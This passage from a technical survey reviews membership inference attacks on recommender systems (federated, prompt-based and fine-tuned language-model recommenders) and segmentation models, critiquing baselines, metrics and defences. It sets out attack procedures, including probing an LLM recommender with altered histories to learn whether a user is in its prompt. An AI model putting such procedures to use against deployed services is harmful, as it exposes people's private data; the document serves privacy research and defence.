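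Interactions with rarely chosen items can be the most sensitive, but they are hard to infer because there is little information about those items. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack against Recommender Systems with Long-tailed Distribution*, built an attack called MINER for this case. It measures the distance from the target item to each recommended item and divides it by log₂(r + 1), where r is the recommended item's rank, so the top item counts in full and the third counts half. MINER then trains two linked classifiers, one on the original interactions and one on a rebalanced set that gives rare items more weight.

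He and colleagues find MINER weak when few false positives are allowed. They also report that using differential privacy to weaken the attack by 40% reduced the recommender's performance by 90%. Their survey distinguishes two easily confused claims: that a user once chose an item, and that the record of this choice was in the training data. A good guess at the user's taste can support the first claim without any evidence that the model was trained on the record.

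Federated training makes it easier to infer single interactions, at least for the company that runs the server. Users' histories stay on their devices. In each round, the server sends the current item vectors to some of the devices. Each device combines them with a private user vector, trains on its own history and returns the updated item vectors. The server therefore receives the changes caused by each user's data before it merges them with other users' changes.

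The changes a device uploads to the item vectors directly reveal which items it used in training, but most of these are negative examples, because the device samples about four for every item the user has interacted with. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, showed that a server can often distinguish the items the user interacted with from the negatives while still following the training protocol. It needs only the uploaded item vectors and settings it chose, such as the learning rate and the ratio of negatives.

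The attack uses the fact that an item's vector changes differently depending on whether the device labels it as real or negative. The server can imitate the device's training with guessed labels. If a guess is right, the resulting vector tends to be closer to the uploaded one. The attack runs as follows:

1. The server labels the user's items "real" or "negative" at random, in the known ratio.
2. It trains a local model on these labels.
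3. It compares each item's vector with the uploaded one and accepts the labels of the closest 20% as correct.
4. It keeps those labels, guesses the rest again, and repeats until it has found enough real items.

At a ratio of one to four, random labels are correct for 68% of items on average, so the first imitation somewhat resembles the real training.

Yuan and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of named items that are real) and recall (the share of real items that are named). Fed-NCF and Fed-LightGCN are federated versions of neural collaborative filtering and LightGCN. Steam-200K covers video games, and the Amazon data cover mobile phones and accessories. K-means here sorts the uploaded vectors into two clusters.

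| Model and dataset | Random guess | K-means | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens-100K | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Fed-NCF, Steam-200K | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam-200K | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The attack predicts about as many items as the user really has, so an F1 of 0.67 means that roughly two-thirds of the predicted items are correct. On MovieLens-100K, users with fewer interactions were more exposed. The survey by He and colleagues reports over 90% accuracy for the attack, but figures that high come from a preliminary test in which the server already had the label of every other item.

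The non-members in this experiment are the sampled negatives, which the user never chose. These were also used in training, so the attack infers which items a user chose rather than whether a record was used. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Items people choose are usually more popular than items drawn at random, so a blind baseline that picked the most popular items would probably score above 0.20. Yuan and colleagues found that giving the server a list of the most popular 10% of items improved the attack in most cases, but they did not test popularity alone.

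The first of the two defences tested was local differential privacy, in which each device adds random noise to its item vectors before uploading them. Enough noise to bring the attack close to chance also seriously damaged the recommendations. For Fed-NCF on Steam-200K, the attack's F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.22, but the share of users whose held-out item appeared in their top ten also fell, from 66% to 22%. For Fed-LightGCN, that share fell less, from 69% to 51%.

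The second defence adds a penalty to the training loss,

loss = recommendation loss + μ‖Vᵤ − V‖,

where V stands for the item vectors the server sent and Vᵤ for those the device returns. The penalty discourages changes to the shared vectors, so more of the learning has to take place in the private user vector. For Fed-NCF on MovieLens-100K it reduced F1 from 0.59 to 0.21 and slightly improved the recommendations. The paper concludes that the attack fell to the level of random guessing in every case, but for Fed-NCF on the Amazon data the lowest F1 was 0.31.

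The penalty also doesn't hide which items changed, and this may be enough to reveal a user's history. In the paper's pseudocode, a device draws new negatives each time it trains, while the real items stay the same. An average MovieLens-100K user has 106 items and would sample about 424 of the other 1,576, so an unrelated item has a 27% chance of appearing in any one round and a 0.14% chance of appearing in five out of five. A server that kept only the items present in all five rounds would have the 106 real ones and about two others. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, but it would be simpler than their attack and probably much more accurate. Adding noise to all the item vectors would make it harder, as would a protocol that showed the server only the sum of many users' uploads.

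In *RAIFLE*, the server makes users' interactions easier to reconstruct by manipulating the features of the items it presents to them.

### Users in a language model's prompt

A recommender built on a language model can hold personal data in two places. Fine-tuning, which is further training on recommendation data, leaves traces of that data in the model's parameters. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged and puts a few example users and their items in the prompt. He et al. distinguish membership in the training data from membership in the prompt, where a member is someone whose history the operator included, whether or not the model trained on it.

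*Membership Inference Attacks on LLM-based Recommender Systems* studies attacks that infer whether a user was included in the model's prompt. The attacker knows the user's name and history but sees only the model's replies. The initial experiments used three open models, Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 billion) and Vicuna (13 billion), with MovieLens-1M and Amazon Digital Music. The researchers split each dataset's users at random into two groups. In each of 500 trials per setting, they drew one, five or ten users from the first group for the prompt and tested one of them as the member. The non-member was a random user from the second group.

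Asking the model whether it had seen the user gave an advantage of over 0.99 against Llama-3 when the prompt contained one example user. The attack weakened on Llama-3 as the number of example users grew. It was useless against Llama-2 and Vicuna because they tended to give the same answer for everyone.

Later versions of the study centre on two attacks that don't require this question, ItemMem and RecInertia. ItemMem relies on the model's short-term memory of the items in its prompt. The attacker asks for recommendations for the named user and checks them for items from the user's history, which the attacker already knows. If the prompt contains the user's films, for instance, some may reappear in the recommendations. This is less likely if the prompt doesn't mention the user.

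RecInertia relies on how firmly the model keeps to what is in its prompt. The initial study tested this idea as a "poisoning" attack:

1. The attacker asks for ten recommendations for the user.
2. They take the user's real history and replace some of the items with the least similar ones they can find.
3. They give the model this false history and ask for ten more recommendations.
4. They convert the titles in both lists to vectors with a general text model and compute the average similarity between the lists. If the second list has changed little, they predict "member".

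For a non-member, the false history is the only information the model has about the person, so it should change the list a lot. For a member, the prompt also contains the real history, which should limit the change. Against Llama-2, this attack had an advantage of over 0.70 on MovieLens-1M and over 0.80 on Amazon Digital Music, equivalent to accuracies of at least 85% and 90%. Including more example users in the prompt again made the attack weaker.

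The similarity measure averages over every pair of titles, so two identical lists do not score 1. If the different titles in a list of ten have an average similarity of 0.3, repeating the list exactly scores 0.37, while a list of ten closely related films could score higher even after several changes. Comparing the score between the two lists with the first list's similarity to itself would correct for this.

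In a later round of experiments, an attack based on memorised items had an advantage above 0.82 on MovieLens-1M against every model tested. The poisoning attack's advantage peaked at about 0.45, but the attack still worked when the operator added defensive instructions to the prompt. Asking the model directly also remained effective against some newer models, and its advantage was above 0.78 for two sizes of GPT-OSS on a dataset of books.

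By contrast, the signal used against collaborative filtering, how closely recommendations resemble the user's history, transferred poorly, with a best advantage of about 0.23. The researchers attribute this partly to the vectors, which came from a general text model and so did not reflect which items the same people like.

Members and non-members came from one random split, so these results do not depend on a distribution shift or a special rule for non-members. Earlier exposure to the data is a smaller concern, although *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) reports that models from the LLaMA and OpenAI families have memorised MovieLens-1M. Because this memorisation should affect both groups equally, it could blur the difference between them but not create one.

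These attacks also show why keeping the prompt's text secret is not enough. In prompt extraction, an attacker gets a model to repeat its instructions, and an operator can train the model to refuse or can filter its output. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLM-based Recommender Systems* notes that similar training could easily stop the direct question. But an attacker using ItemMem or RecInertia only requests recommendations, which is the service's normal function. The attacker already knows the user's history and only needs to learn whether it is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to repeat any of the prompt. An operator could avoid the risk by using invented users as examples.

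### Records used to fine-tune a language model

In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) study membership in the training data. They attack versions of T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA3 fine-tuned to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a user's history and asked, for example, whether the user will like a certain film. Membership is defined for each such record. They used 80% of each dataset for fine-tuning and treated the other 20% as non-members. They assume that the attacker already has 5% of the members, as well as non-members from public sources.

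The attack uses distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A shadow model imitates the target in the same way on all data. Here, the attacker instead trains the student differently on known members and known non-members, to make the two groups easier to tell apart. There are two losses. The soft loss measures how far the student's word probabilities are from the target's. The hard loss, as the paper's formula defines it, measures how well the student predicts the membership label itself. The student trains first on non-members and then on members, with

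non-member loss = (1 − α) · hard + α · soft,

member loss = α · hard + (1 − α) · soft.

With α close to 1, the student mostly copies the target on non-members and mostly learns the label on members.

The attacker then feeds each candidate record to the student and extracts four features: the student's confidence, its entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible answers), its loss, and a vector of 512 numbers from its second-to-last layer. Small neural networks expand each of the first three features to 512 numbers so that the vector does not outweigh them. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, then predicts membership from all four features. On MovieLens with a T5 target, the AUC was 0.84 with the loss alone, 0.62 with the vector alone, and 0.91 with all four features.

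For T5, Li and colleagues compared the attack with one based on a shadow model:

| Dataset | Shadow model, AUC | Distillation, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Last.FM (music) | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| MovieLens | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Book-Crossing | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Delicious (web bookmarks) | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Results for the other targets vary more. With a student from the same model family, the attack on LLaMA3 reached 0.99 on MovieLens and between 0.60 and 0.77 on the other three datasets. On GPT-2 it reached 0.69 on MovieLens but was no better than chance on those three.

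Li and colleagues conclude that existing attacks on language models do not work consistently on language-model recommenders, but their results for one attack, Min-k%++, are stronger than this suggests. Min-k%++ scores a text by its least likely words, and against T5 it had an AUC of 0.86 on MovieLens and 0.87 on Book-Crossing. Against LLaMA3 on MovieLens its AUC was 0.09, which becomes 0.91 if the attacker reverses the predictions. An attacker who already knows some members could use them to find out whether to do this.

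A more serious doubt is that the distillation attack may have detected the student's training data rather than the target's. Its features come from the student, so they also reflect what the student trained on. Most of the MovieLens recall figures are whole multiples of 1/80, which suggests a test on 80 members, a fifth of the 400 that the attacker is assumed to know. The paper does not say whether the student had trained on those 80, as this explanation requires. The best values of α fit the explanation, because on three of the four datasets they were 0.9 or 1, where the student treats the two groups most differently.

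Li and colleagues could settle the question by distilling a second student from a model trained on none of the records and comparing the two AUCs. They did not rule out a distribution shift, so they could also choose the 20% of non-members at random and run a blind baseline. They tested no defences and did not report TPR at low FPR.

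## Segmentation models that return probabilities for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. Driving systems use it to interpret street scenes, and doctors use it to outline organs and diseased tissue in scans. A segmentation model returns a set of probabilities for every pixel, whereas a classifier returns one set for the whole image. With 19 classes, the output for a photograph of two million pixels is 38 million numbers, so an attacker sees far more than the ranked list a recommender shows.

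These models learn from dense labels, masks that give the correct class of every pixel. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes a widely used collection of street scenes filmed from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany. The collection includes 5,000 images labelled in fine detail, which took an average of more than an hour and a half each to label and check.

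The usual measure of a segmentation model's quality is intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that class by the number either the model or the mask assigns to it. The mean over all classes, mIoU, is 100 for a perfect model.

He, Rahimian and colleagues (2019), in *Segmentations-Leak*, developed the first membership inference attacks on segmentation models. The attacks test whether an image together with its mask was in the training data. They saw the attacks as a way to expose private information in the images and to help the owner of an expensive dataset find out whether someone has trained a model on it without permission.

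### From single pixels to a map of losses

He et al. found that an attacker who treats segmentation as two million separate classification problems, one per pixel, learns little about membership from any single pixel. A model usually labels the middle of a road correctly and with high confidence, whether or not it trained on the photograph.

Membership inference attacks on segmentation models work better when they combine the losses of several pixels. Shafran, Peleg and Hoshen (2021) tested this in *Membership Inference Attacks are Easier on Difficult Problems*, using three segmentation models trained on ADE20K, a dataset of varied everyday scenes. They started with the loss on one randomly chosen pixel, which amounts to attacking an ordinary classifier, then averaged the loss over more pixels. The attack became more successful as the number rose towards 200. But predictions for nearby pixels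 tend to be right or wrong together, which limits the gain from averaging.

An average also discards the arrangement of the losses. He and colleagues preserve it in what they call a structured loss map. If P(i,j,c) is the probability the model gives to class c at pixel (i,j), and Y(i,j,c) is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others, the map is

SLM(i,j) = − Σ_c Y(i,j,c) · log P(i,j,c).

Only the true class contributes to the sum, so each entry is the ordinary classification loss for one pixel. Consider two images of four pixels each, with the loss maps

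| Image A | | Image B | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The mean loss is 0.5 for both images, so a loss threshold cannot distinguish them. But on image A the model gave the true class a probability of about 61% at every pixel, while on image B it gave the true class 100% at three pixels and only 14% at the fourth. A classifier that receives the whole map can learn which pattern is more common among members.

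The alternative is to give the classifier the model's probabilities and the true mask, stacked into one block of data. The loss map usually worked better, perhaps because the classifier doesn't first have to learn how to compare a prediction with its mask. In principle, the stack should support an attack at least as good, since it contains everything in the loss map and also the probabilities the model gave to wrong classes.

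Both methods require the true mask, which is much harder to obtain than the class of a photograph. A dataset's owner already has the masks, but an outsider with only the photograph would have to draw one, and it would differ from the mask used in training. When Cordts and colleagues had different annotators label the same 30 images, 96% of pixels received the same label. If the remaining differences lie mostly along the edges of objects, they would affect the regions that provide much of the attack's evidence.

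### Choosing patches and averaging their scores

The full attack works on patches of an image:

1. The attacker trains a shadow segmentation model.
2. They query it with its members and non-members, compute the loss maps or stacks, and cut these into patches. Each patch covers 713 × 713 pixels of the photograph, which the attack represents as a 90 × 90 map.
3. They train a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with 50 layers, to distinguish members' patches from non-members' patches.
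4. For an image under test, they query the target model and draw patches at random locations. They reject patches where the loss is very low or the confidence very high, and draw others.
5. They average the network's scores over the N patches they keep:

A = (1/N) · Σ A_P(Xⁱ, Yⁱ),

where Xⁱ and Yⁱ are the i-th patch and its mask, and A_P is the network's score for that patch.

An invented example shows why rejecting easy patches can help. Suppose road, sky and other easy regions fill 95% of a photograph, and their average loss is 0.02 for both members and non-members. In the other 5%, around poles, cyclists and the edges of objects, the average loss is 0.5 for members and 0.8 for non-members. The mean loss of the whole image is 0.044 for members and 0.059 for non-members, a difference of only 0.015. A change in lighting that shifts the loss on the easy regions by 0.02 could hide that difference.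 In a patch of only difficult pixels, the difference is 0.3.

He and colleagues also examined which parts of an image most influenced the patch network. These were often particular objects or the borders between two classes, which fits this explanation. Rejection helped most when the attacker used very few patches, because a single patch of plain road could then dominate the result.

They reduced the patch maps in stages from 90 × 90 to 15 × 15 to test how much the arrangement of losses matters. Smaller patches were harder to classify individually, but when the attacker averaged 20 or 30 of them, the result for the whole image was close to that from five large patches. Spatial structure and averaging can therefore partly replace each other, though the largest patches still gave the best result.

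### Attacks with the same data and with other datasets

He and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of knowledge. In the first, the attacker knows the target's architecture and has data from the same collection. The target and shadow models were both PSPNets, a common segmentation architecture, trained on separate parts of Cityscapes. The target had 1,488 members and 912 non-members, and the shadow had 555 members and 520 non-members.

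The attacker in this setting first queries the target with their own images, ranks them by the target's confidence or loss, and trains the shadow on the top-ranked ones. If these images were easier from the start, the patch network may learn to recognise easy images as well as signs of training.

In the second setting, the attacker knows only the target's task and classes. The targets were a PSPNet and an UperNet, another segmentation architecture, both trained on the official Cityscapes training set of 2,975 images. The 500 validation images served as non-members. One shadow model, a DeepLab-v3+, was trained on 4,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of street scenes with the same 19 classes, and the other, a DPC network, on 10,000 images from Mapillary Vistas. Mapillary has 65 classes, so He and colleagues merged some to match the Cityscapes classes and ignored the rest.

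The table gives the AUC. The attacks on random patches, with or without rejection, averaged ten patches per image.

| Attack | PSPNet, Cityscapes shadow | PSPNet, BDD100K shadow | UperNet, BDD100K shadow | PSPNet, Mapillary shadow | UperNet, Mapillary shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.749 | 0.814 | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.724 |
| Stacking, whole image | 0.812 | 0.850 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.688 |
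| Loss map, whole image | 0.826 | 0.891 | 0.763 | 0.735 | 0.683 |
| Stacking, random patches | 0.827 | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.855 |
| Loss map, random patches | 0.846 | 0.908 | 0.943 | 0.777 | 0.794 |
| Stacking, with rejection | 0.830 | 0.863 | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.861 |
| Loss map, with rejection | 0.871 | 0.911 | 0.949 | 0.778 | 0.820 |

He and colleagues adapted three attacks on classifiers to segmentation. One ranks images by their mean loss, which requires no shadow model, so its AUC is the same with either shadow dataset. Another averages the target's confidence over all pixels, and its AUC was only 0.634 against the PSPNet and 0.592 against the UperNet in the second setting. The third trains a classifier on the probabilities at single pixels and averages its scores. It failed when the shadow data came from Mapillary.

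The loss map with rejection is the best attack in the first three columns. Patches matter most for the UperNet with the BDD100K shadow. They raise the loss map's AUC from 0.763 for the whole image to 0.943, even though the same network does the scoring.

The results differ when the shadow model is trained on Mapillary. The mean loss does better than every trained attack against the PSPNet, and stacking does better than the loss map against the UperNet. A pattern of losses learned on one dataset therefore doesn't always carry over to another. One possible reason is that the Mapillary shadow trained on more images than the target did and may have overfitted less, which would give the patch network a weaker pattern to learn from.

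Spatial structure also adds little where the mean loss is already a strong signal. Shafran and colleagues attacked three publicly available models trained on ADE20K. Using the mean loss alone, they reached AUCs of 0.968 and 0.957 against two UperNets and 0.837 against HRNetV2. They attribute such results partly to the difficulty of the task, because memorising training examples helps a model more when an image leaves much uncertainty about the correct output.

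They improved these results with a form of calibration that needs no shadow model. For each image, the attacker fits a simple linear formula that predicts the correct output from general image features. They fit it on 70% of the positions in the image and measure its error on the other 30%. A large error suggests that the image is hard for any model. The attacker then computes

membership error = (target's loss) − (error of the linear formula),

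and predicts "member" if the result is below a threshold. This raised the AUC to 0.981, 0.969 and 0.859. By contrast, estimating difficulty with a shadow model trained on 100 images lowered the AUC against the two UperNets to 0.795 and 0.760. A shadow model that has learned too little can be worse than no calibration at all.

### Why the F-scores look better than they are

He and colleagues also report F-scores (F1 scores). In the second setting, the loss map with rejection scored between 0.935 and 0.962. They compare these figures with 0.631, the score of an attacker who tosses a coin for each image, and conclude that the models leak severely.

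The coin is a poor baseline because 86% of the test images were members. An attacker who calls every image a member has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2,975/3,475, or 0.856. The F-score is then

2 · 0.856 · 1 / (0.856 + 1) = 0.92.

He et al. report each attack's highest F-score over all possible thresholds. The lowest threshold labels every image a member, which scores 0.92 in the second setting, so no attack there could have scored less. Averaging the target's confidence has an F-score of 0.923 against the UperNet, although its AUC of 0.592 is close to chance. The best attack scores about halfway between 0.92 and 1. In the first setting, labelling every image a member scores 0.77, compared with 0.867 for the best attack.

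The AUC doesn't depend on the share of members, so it is the better measure here. Neither measure shows how many members the attack would find at a very low false-positive rate (FPR). With 500 non-members, a single false positive gives an FPR of 0.2%, so the experiment is too small to measure the true-positive rate at an FPR of 0.1%.

### Members and non-members from different cities

The second setting has a more basic problem because members and non-members never come from the same city, which builds a distribution shift into the experiment. Cordts and colleagues placed each Cityscapes city entirely in the training, validation or test set so that models would be evaluated on unfamiliar streets. The code that He and colleagues released as *segmentation membership inference* (2020) confirms that the attacked UperNet trained on the 2,975 official training images.

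This could raise the AUC in two ways. The validation cities might be harder to segment, in which case any model would have a higher loss on them. Or the target might do better on all photographs of its training cities, including those it was not trained on, because it has learned their buildings, road surfaces and street furniture. The attack would then detect a familiar city rather than a particular photograph. The patch networks were not trained on Cityscapes, so they could not have learned to recognise its cities, but they could still respond to a lower loss from either cause.

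Cordts and colleagues provide some evidence against the first possibility. They balanced the three sets by city size, location and time of year. They then trained a model on the validation images and evaluated it on different parts of the test set. Its performance varied by less than 1.5 percentage points with city size and location, although it was 3.8 points better on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. But none of the test cities appeared in the model's training images, so the experiment does not measure how much a model gains on other photographs of a city it was trained on.

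The attack results give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. The mean loss has an AUC of 0.749 against the PSPNet in the first setting and 0.814 against the one in the second setting, even though the second model trained on twice as many images, which normally reduces overfitting. This attack does not use the shadow models to rank images, so they cannot explain the increase. The use of separate cities could explain it if the first setting mixed cities. Differences in training could also explain it, since the second PSPNet had a much higher mIoU, 79.7 compared with 59.9.

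A random split can avoid the problem. Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, drew Cityscapes members and non-members at random, and their code, *seg-mia*, takes the images from the official training folder. A stacking attack was right 85.1% of the time and an attack using the mean loss 79.8%, where chance is 50%. Models trained on Cityscapes can therefore reveal whether an individual image was in the training set, even when members and non-members come from the same cities. But the target model trained on only 400 images, so it probably memorised more of each one than a model trained on 2,975 images would. The result is evidence that the leak exists, but it does not support an AUC of 0.949 for the larger training set.

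A direct test would be to hold back some photographs from every training city, then compare the target's loss on its members, on the held-back photographs and on photographs of new cities. The difference between the first two groups would reflect membership, and the difference between the last two would reflect familiarity with the city. If familiarity accounts for much of the signal, the attack could lead a dataset owner who suspects misuse to accuse a competitor who filmed the same streets independently.

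### Defences and their cost

He et al. tested four defences against attacks on random patches. The simplest, returning only the most likely class for each pixel, lowered the attacks' AUC only slightly, because an attacker can still see which pixels the model gets wrong. Attacks can therefore remain effective against segmentation models that return only hard labels.

In the second setting, adding Gaussian noise to the probabilities reduced the attack's AUC from about 0.9 to below 0.6 and lowered mIoU by only 0.2 points. The noise was much less effective in the first setting, where the attacker's shadow model used the same noise. Noise strong enough to reduce the target's mIoU from 59.9 to 23.2 still left the AUC above 0.75. The defence seems to depend mainly on the attacker not expecting it. If the service draws new noise for each query, an attacker could send the same image 100 times and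 average the answers, which would reduce the random part of the noise to about a tenth. He and colleagues did not test this.

The third defence is dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. Developers often use it during training to limit overfitting, but He and colleagues kept it on when the model answered queries. This weakened the attack slightly, but high dropout rates seriously damaged the segmentation.

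They recommend DP-SGD, which protected membership in every setting they tested. With the least noise, it lowered mIoU by 0.75 to 1.36 points. But they acknowledge that they added too little noise for a tight privacy guarantee, so the result covers only the attacks they ran.

Later work found that DP-SGD reduced the quality of models' outputs more. Shafran and colleagues tried several common configurations, and none produced acceptable images. Chobola and colleagues trained a model on liver scans with a guarantee of ε = 8.5. The accuracy of the stacking attack fell from 85.3% to 50.2%, essentially chance, but the model's outlines of the liver became much worse. The protection against these particular attacks was far better than the formal guarantee requires. Since e^8.5 is about 4,900, the guarantee sets no useful limit on the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

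*From Gradient Clipping to Structural Refinement* (Parsarad, Shandilya and Wagner, 2026) studies DP-SGD for segmenting scans of the retina and lungs. Many standard segmentation networks need changes before they can use DP-SGD because they contain batch normalisation, which rescales each image's values using the other images in the same training batch. One image can then affect the gradients of the others, so clipping each gradient separately no longer limits that image's influence. Parsarad and colleagues replace batch normalisation with a step that treats each image separately. They also smooth the predicted shapes, filling gaps in thin layers of the retina and removing isolated specks. Adapting the smoothing to the thickness of each layer improved the overlap between prediction and mask by up to 1–2%.

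Their main experiments use ε = 200, which they justify by noting that even very weak guarantees can prevent attackers from reconstructing training images. But ε = 200 sets no practical limit on membership inference.

Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping*, instead narrow the guarantee to the private part of an image, which in a street scene may be only a face or a number plate. Segmentation models often train on random crops, and a crop that misses the number plate cannot reveal anything about it. If half of all crops miss the plate, it takes part in training half as often as the photograph, and the same noise gives it a stronger guarantee. In experiments on Cityscapes and another collection of driving scenes, this improved the trade-off between privacy and segmentation quality without any change to the training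 method. Because the guarantee covers a change to one small region of a photograph, it limits what an attacker can learn about the number plate but gives much weaker protection against an attacker trying to find out whether the model trained on the photograph at all.

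## Segmentation models that return only labels, and attackers who poison training

A segmentation service can hide the model's confidence by returning only the most likely class for each pixel, but the output still reveals the model's mistakes. Returning only labels barely weakened the attack by He and colleagues, and the attack by Shafran and colleagues worked as well with labels as with probabilities.

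An invented example shows why labels can be enough to infer membership. Suppose a model labels 97% of pixels correctly in its training images and 94% in other images. An attacker who looks at one pixel and guesses "member" if its label is right has an AUC of 0.515. But if each image contained the equivalent of 200 independent pixels, a member would average 6 errors and a non-member 12, and counting errors would give an AUC of about 0.93.

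### An attack designed for labels

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses In Semantic Segmentation Models*, developed the first attack designed for segmentation models that return only labels. The attacker has a photograph and its true mask, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker trains a shadow segmentation model on similar images.
2. They make slightly altered copies of each image. They can shift it, rotate it, change its brightness, contrast, hue or saturation, or pick among these changes at random. Shifting produces five images including the original, and rotation produces three.
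3. They query the model with each copy and convert the returned mask into layers, one per class, with a 1 where the mask shows that class and a 0 elsewhere.
4. They average the converted masks: M = Σ λᵢMᵢ, where the weights λᵢ add up to 1.
5. They stack M with the true mask, converted in the same way, and cut the result into patches.
6. A ResNet-50 trained on the shadow model's patches scores each patch. The attacker averages the scores and predicts "member" if the result is at least 0.5.

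The fourth step creates a substitute for the missing probabilities. If four of five equally weighted copies label a pixel "road" and one labels it "pavement", the pixel gets 0.8 for road and 0.2 for pavement.

Zhang and colleagues randomly divided Cityscapes into four equal parts, which served as members and non-members for the target and shadow models. When both models were PSPNets, the attack reached an AUC of 0.979. Its accuracy was about 90% or higher on BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas.

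The AUC is well above the 0.871 that He and colleagues achieved with full probabilities. Labels cannot contain more information than probabilities, because anyone can compute the labels from the probabilities. But the two studies attacked different target models, and Zhang and colleagues also changed how the attacker represents the masks and chooses patches. Their best version covers the image with a regular grid of patches. A version with a loss map and random patches, as in the earlier attack, had an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.846 for its closest equivalent.

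The AUC was 0.976 when the shadow model trained on a different dataset from the target, but this result is harder to interpret because the test set was probably unbalanced. For a simpler version of the attack in the same setting, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.959 and an AUC of 0.907. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an F1 that high would imply an AUC of at least 0.91. The test set may have been the official Cityscapes split that He and colleagues used, in which the non-members come from different cities.

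Removing the altered copies, the stacking and the patches together reduced the attack's score from about 0.95 to 0.55. The copies seem to matter least, since the attack still scored at least 0.9 without them and some kinds of copy made it worse. A single query with the original image is therefore nearly enough, so limiting the number of queries would do little to protect a service. The way the attacker represents the masks matters much more. When Zhang and colleagues stacked the raw class numbers instead of converting them into layers, the attack was no better than chance. Class numbers are arbitrary codes, so the differences between them have no meaning.

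Zhang and colleagues tested two defences. Raising the dropout rate during training from 0.1 to 0.9 barely helped, lowering the attack's accuracy from 0.81 to 0.78. DP-SGD lowered it to 0.58 and reduced the target's mIoU by 3%. But ε was between 10⁹ and 10¹³, too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the protection may not hold against other attacks. Both tests used the weaker loss-map version of the attack, and Zhang and colleagues describe adding noise only to the target's training. An attacker who trained the shadow model with the same noise might do better.

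With more noise, accuracy fell to about 0.4, but an attacker who reversed every answer would then be right about 60% of the time.

### Attacks on medical images

Chobola and colleagues tested the labels-only defence on medical images as well as street scenes. Their targets were U-Nets, a design common in medical imaging. One group of models marked the liver in slices of CT scans, another marked polyps in images of the gut, and a third labelled Cityscapes scenes. They compared three attacks:

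- The output-only attack trains a classifier on the model's output, without the true mask.
- The stacking attack adds the true mask.
- The mean-loss attack predicts "member" if the image's loss is no higher than the shadow model's average training loss.

The table gives the accuracy of each attack before and after the model switches to returning only labels. Chance is 50%.

| Attack | Liver | Polyps | Street scenes |
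|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 60.9% (labels not tested) | 75.8% → 59.8% | 85.1% → 84.3% |
| Stacking | 85.3% → 67.0% | 93.3% → 89.5% | 85.1% → 84.6% |
| Mean loss | 80.6% → 75.3% | 80.5% → 72.3% | 79.8% → 79.3% |

Hiding the probabilities somewhat protected the medical models, which only separate one kind of tissue from the background, but barely protected the street-scene model.

The output-only attack on street scenes was right 84.3% of the time, which is surprising because the attacker had neither probabilities nor a true mask. An outsider with just a photograph could run this attack. Chobola and colleagues expected masks of training images to have finer detail, which a classifier could learn to recognise. But when Zhang and colleagues left out the step that combines predictions with the true mask, their attack on Cityscapes was only about 60% accurate. Chobola and colleagues' target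 model had a small training set, which may explain the difference.

The attacks' accuracy also depends on the shadow model. Against a liver model with a ResNet-34 encoder (the part that extracts features from the image), the stacking attack was 85.7% accurate when the shadow model used the same encoder, 69.0% with a MobileNetV2 encoder and 66.8% with a VGG11. The mean-loss attack was more accurate than the stacking attack with the mismatched encoders, at 76.0% and 68.1% respectively. It was also the best of the three attacks at false-positive rates up to 10%.

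Chobola and colleagues also chose the medical members and non-members at random, but they split the liver data by image rather than by patient, so slices from the same patient could fall into both groups. The experiment therefore tests whether a particular slice was in the training data. A non-member slice may have a low loss because the model trained on a neighbouring slice. An attack on whole patients could be more accurate if no patient had slices in both groups.

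Increasing the training data from 500 to 900 liver images reduced the stacking attack's accuracy from 85.7% to 65.2%. Longer training raised the mean-loss attack's accuracy from 54.3% after 40 passes through the data to 88.7% after 100. Some of this increase probably comes from the threshold. The shadow models always trained for 70 passes, so a target trained for only 40 would tend to have losses above the threshold even on its own members. Reporting the AUC would have separated this effect from a real change in leakage.

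### Whether a larger output leaks more

One argument that segmentation might leak more than classification is that its output is larger. Shafran and colleagues' attack gets a loss measurement from every pixel, while an ordinary classifier provides only one per image.

Their other explanation is the difficulty of the task. To correct for it, they multiply the error of a simple linear predictor by a weight, α, and subtract the product from the target's loss. A lower result suggests membership.

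For example, with α = 0.5, an easy non-member with a loss of 0.10 and a predictor error of 0.06 gets a corrected score of 0.07. A hard member with a loss of 0.15 and a predictor error of 0.30 gets 0. Ranking by loss alone would make the non-member seem more likely to be a member, and the correction reverses that order.

The correction also helped on medical images. It raised the AUC from 0.972 to 0.990 against Inf-Net, which marks signs of COVID-19 in lung scans, and from 0.960 to 0.964 against PraNet, which marks polyps.

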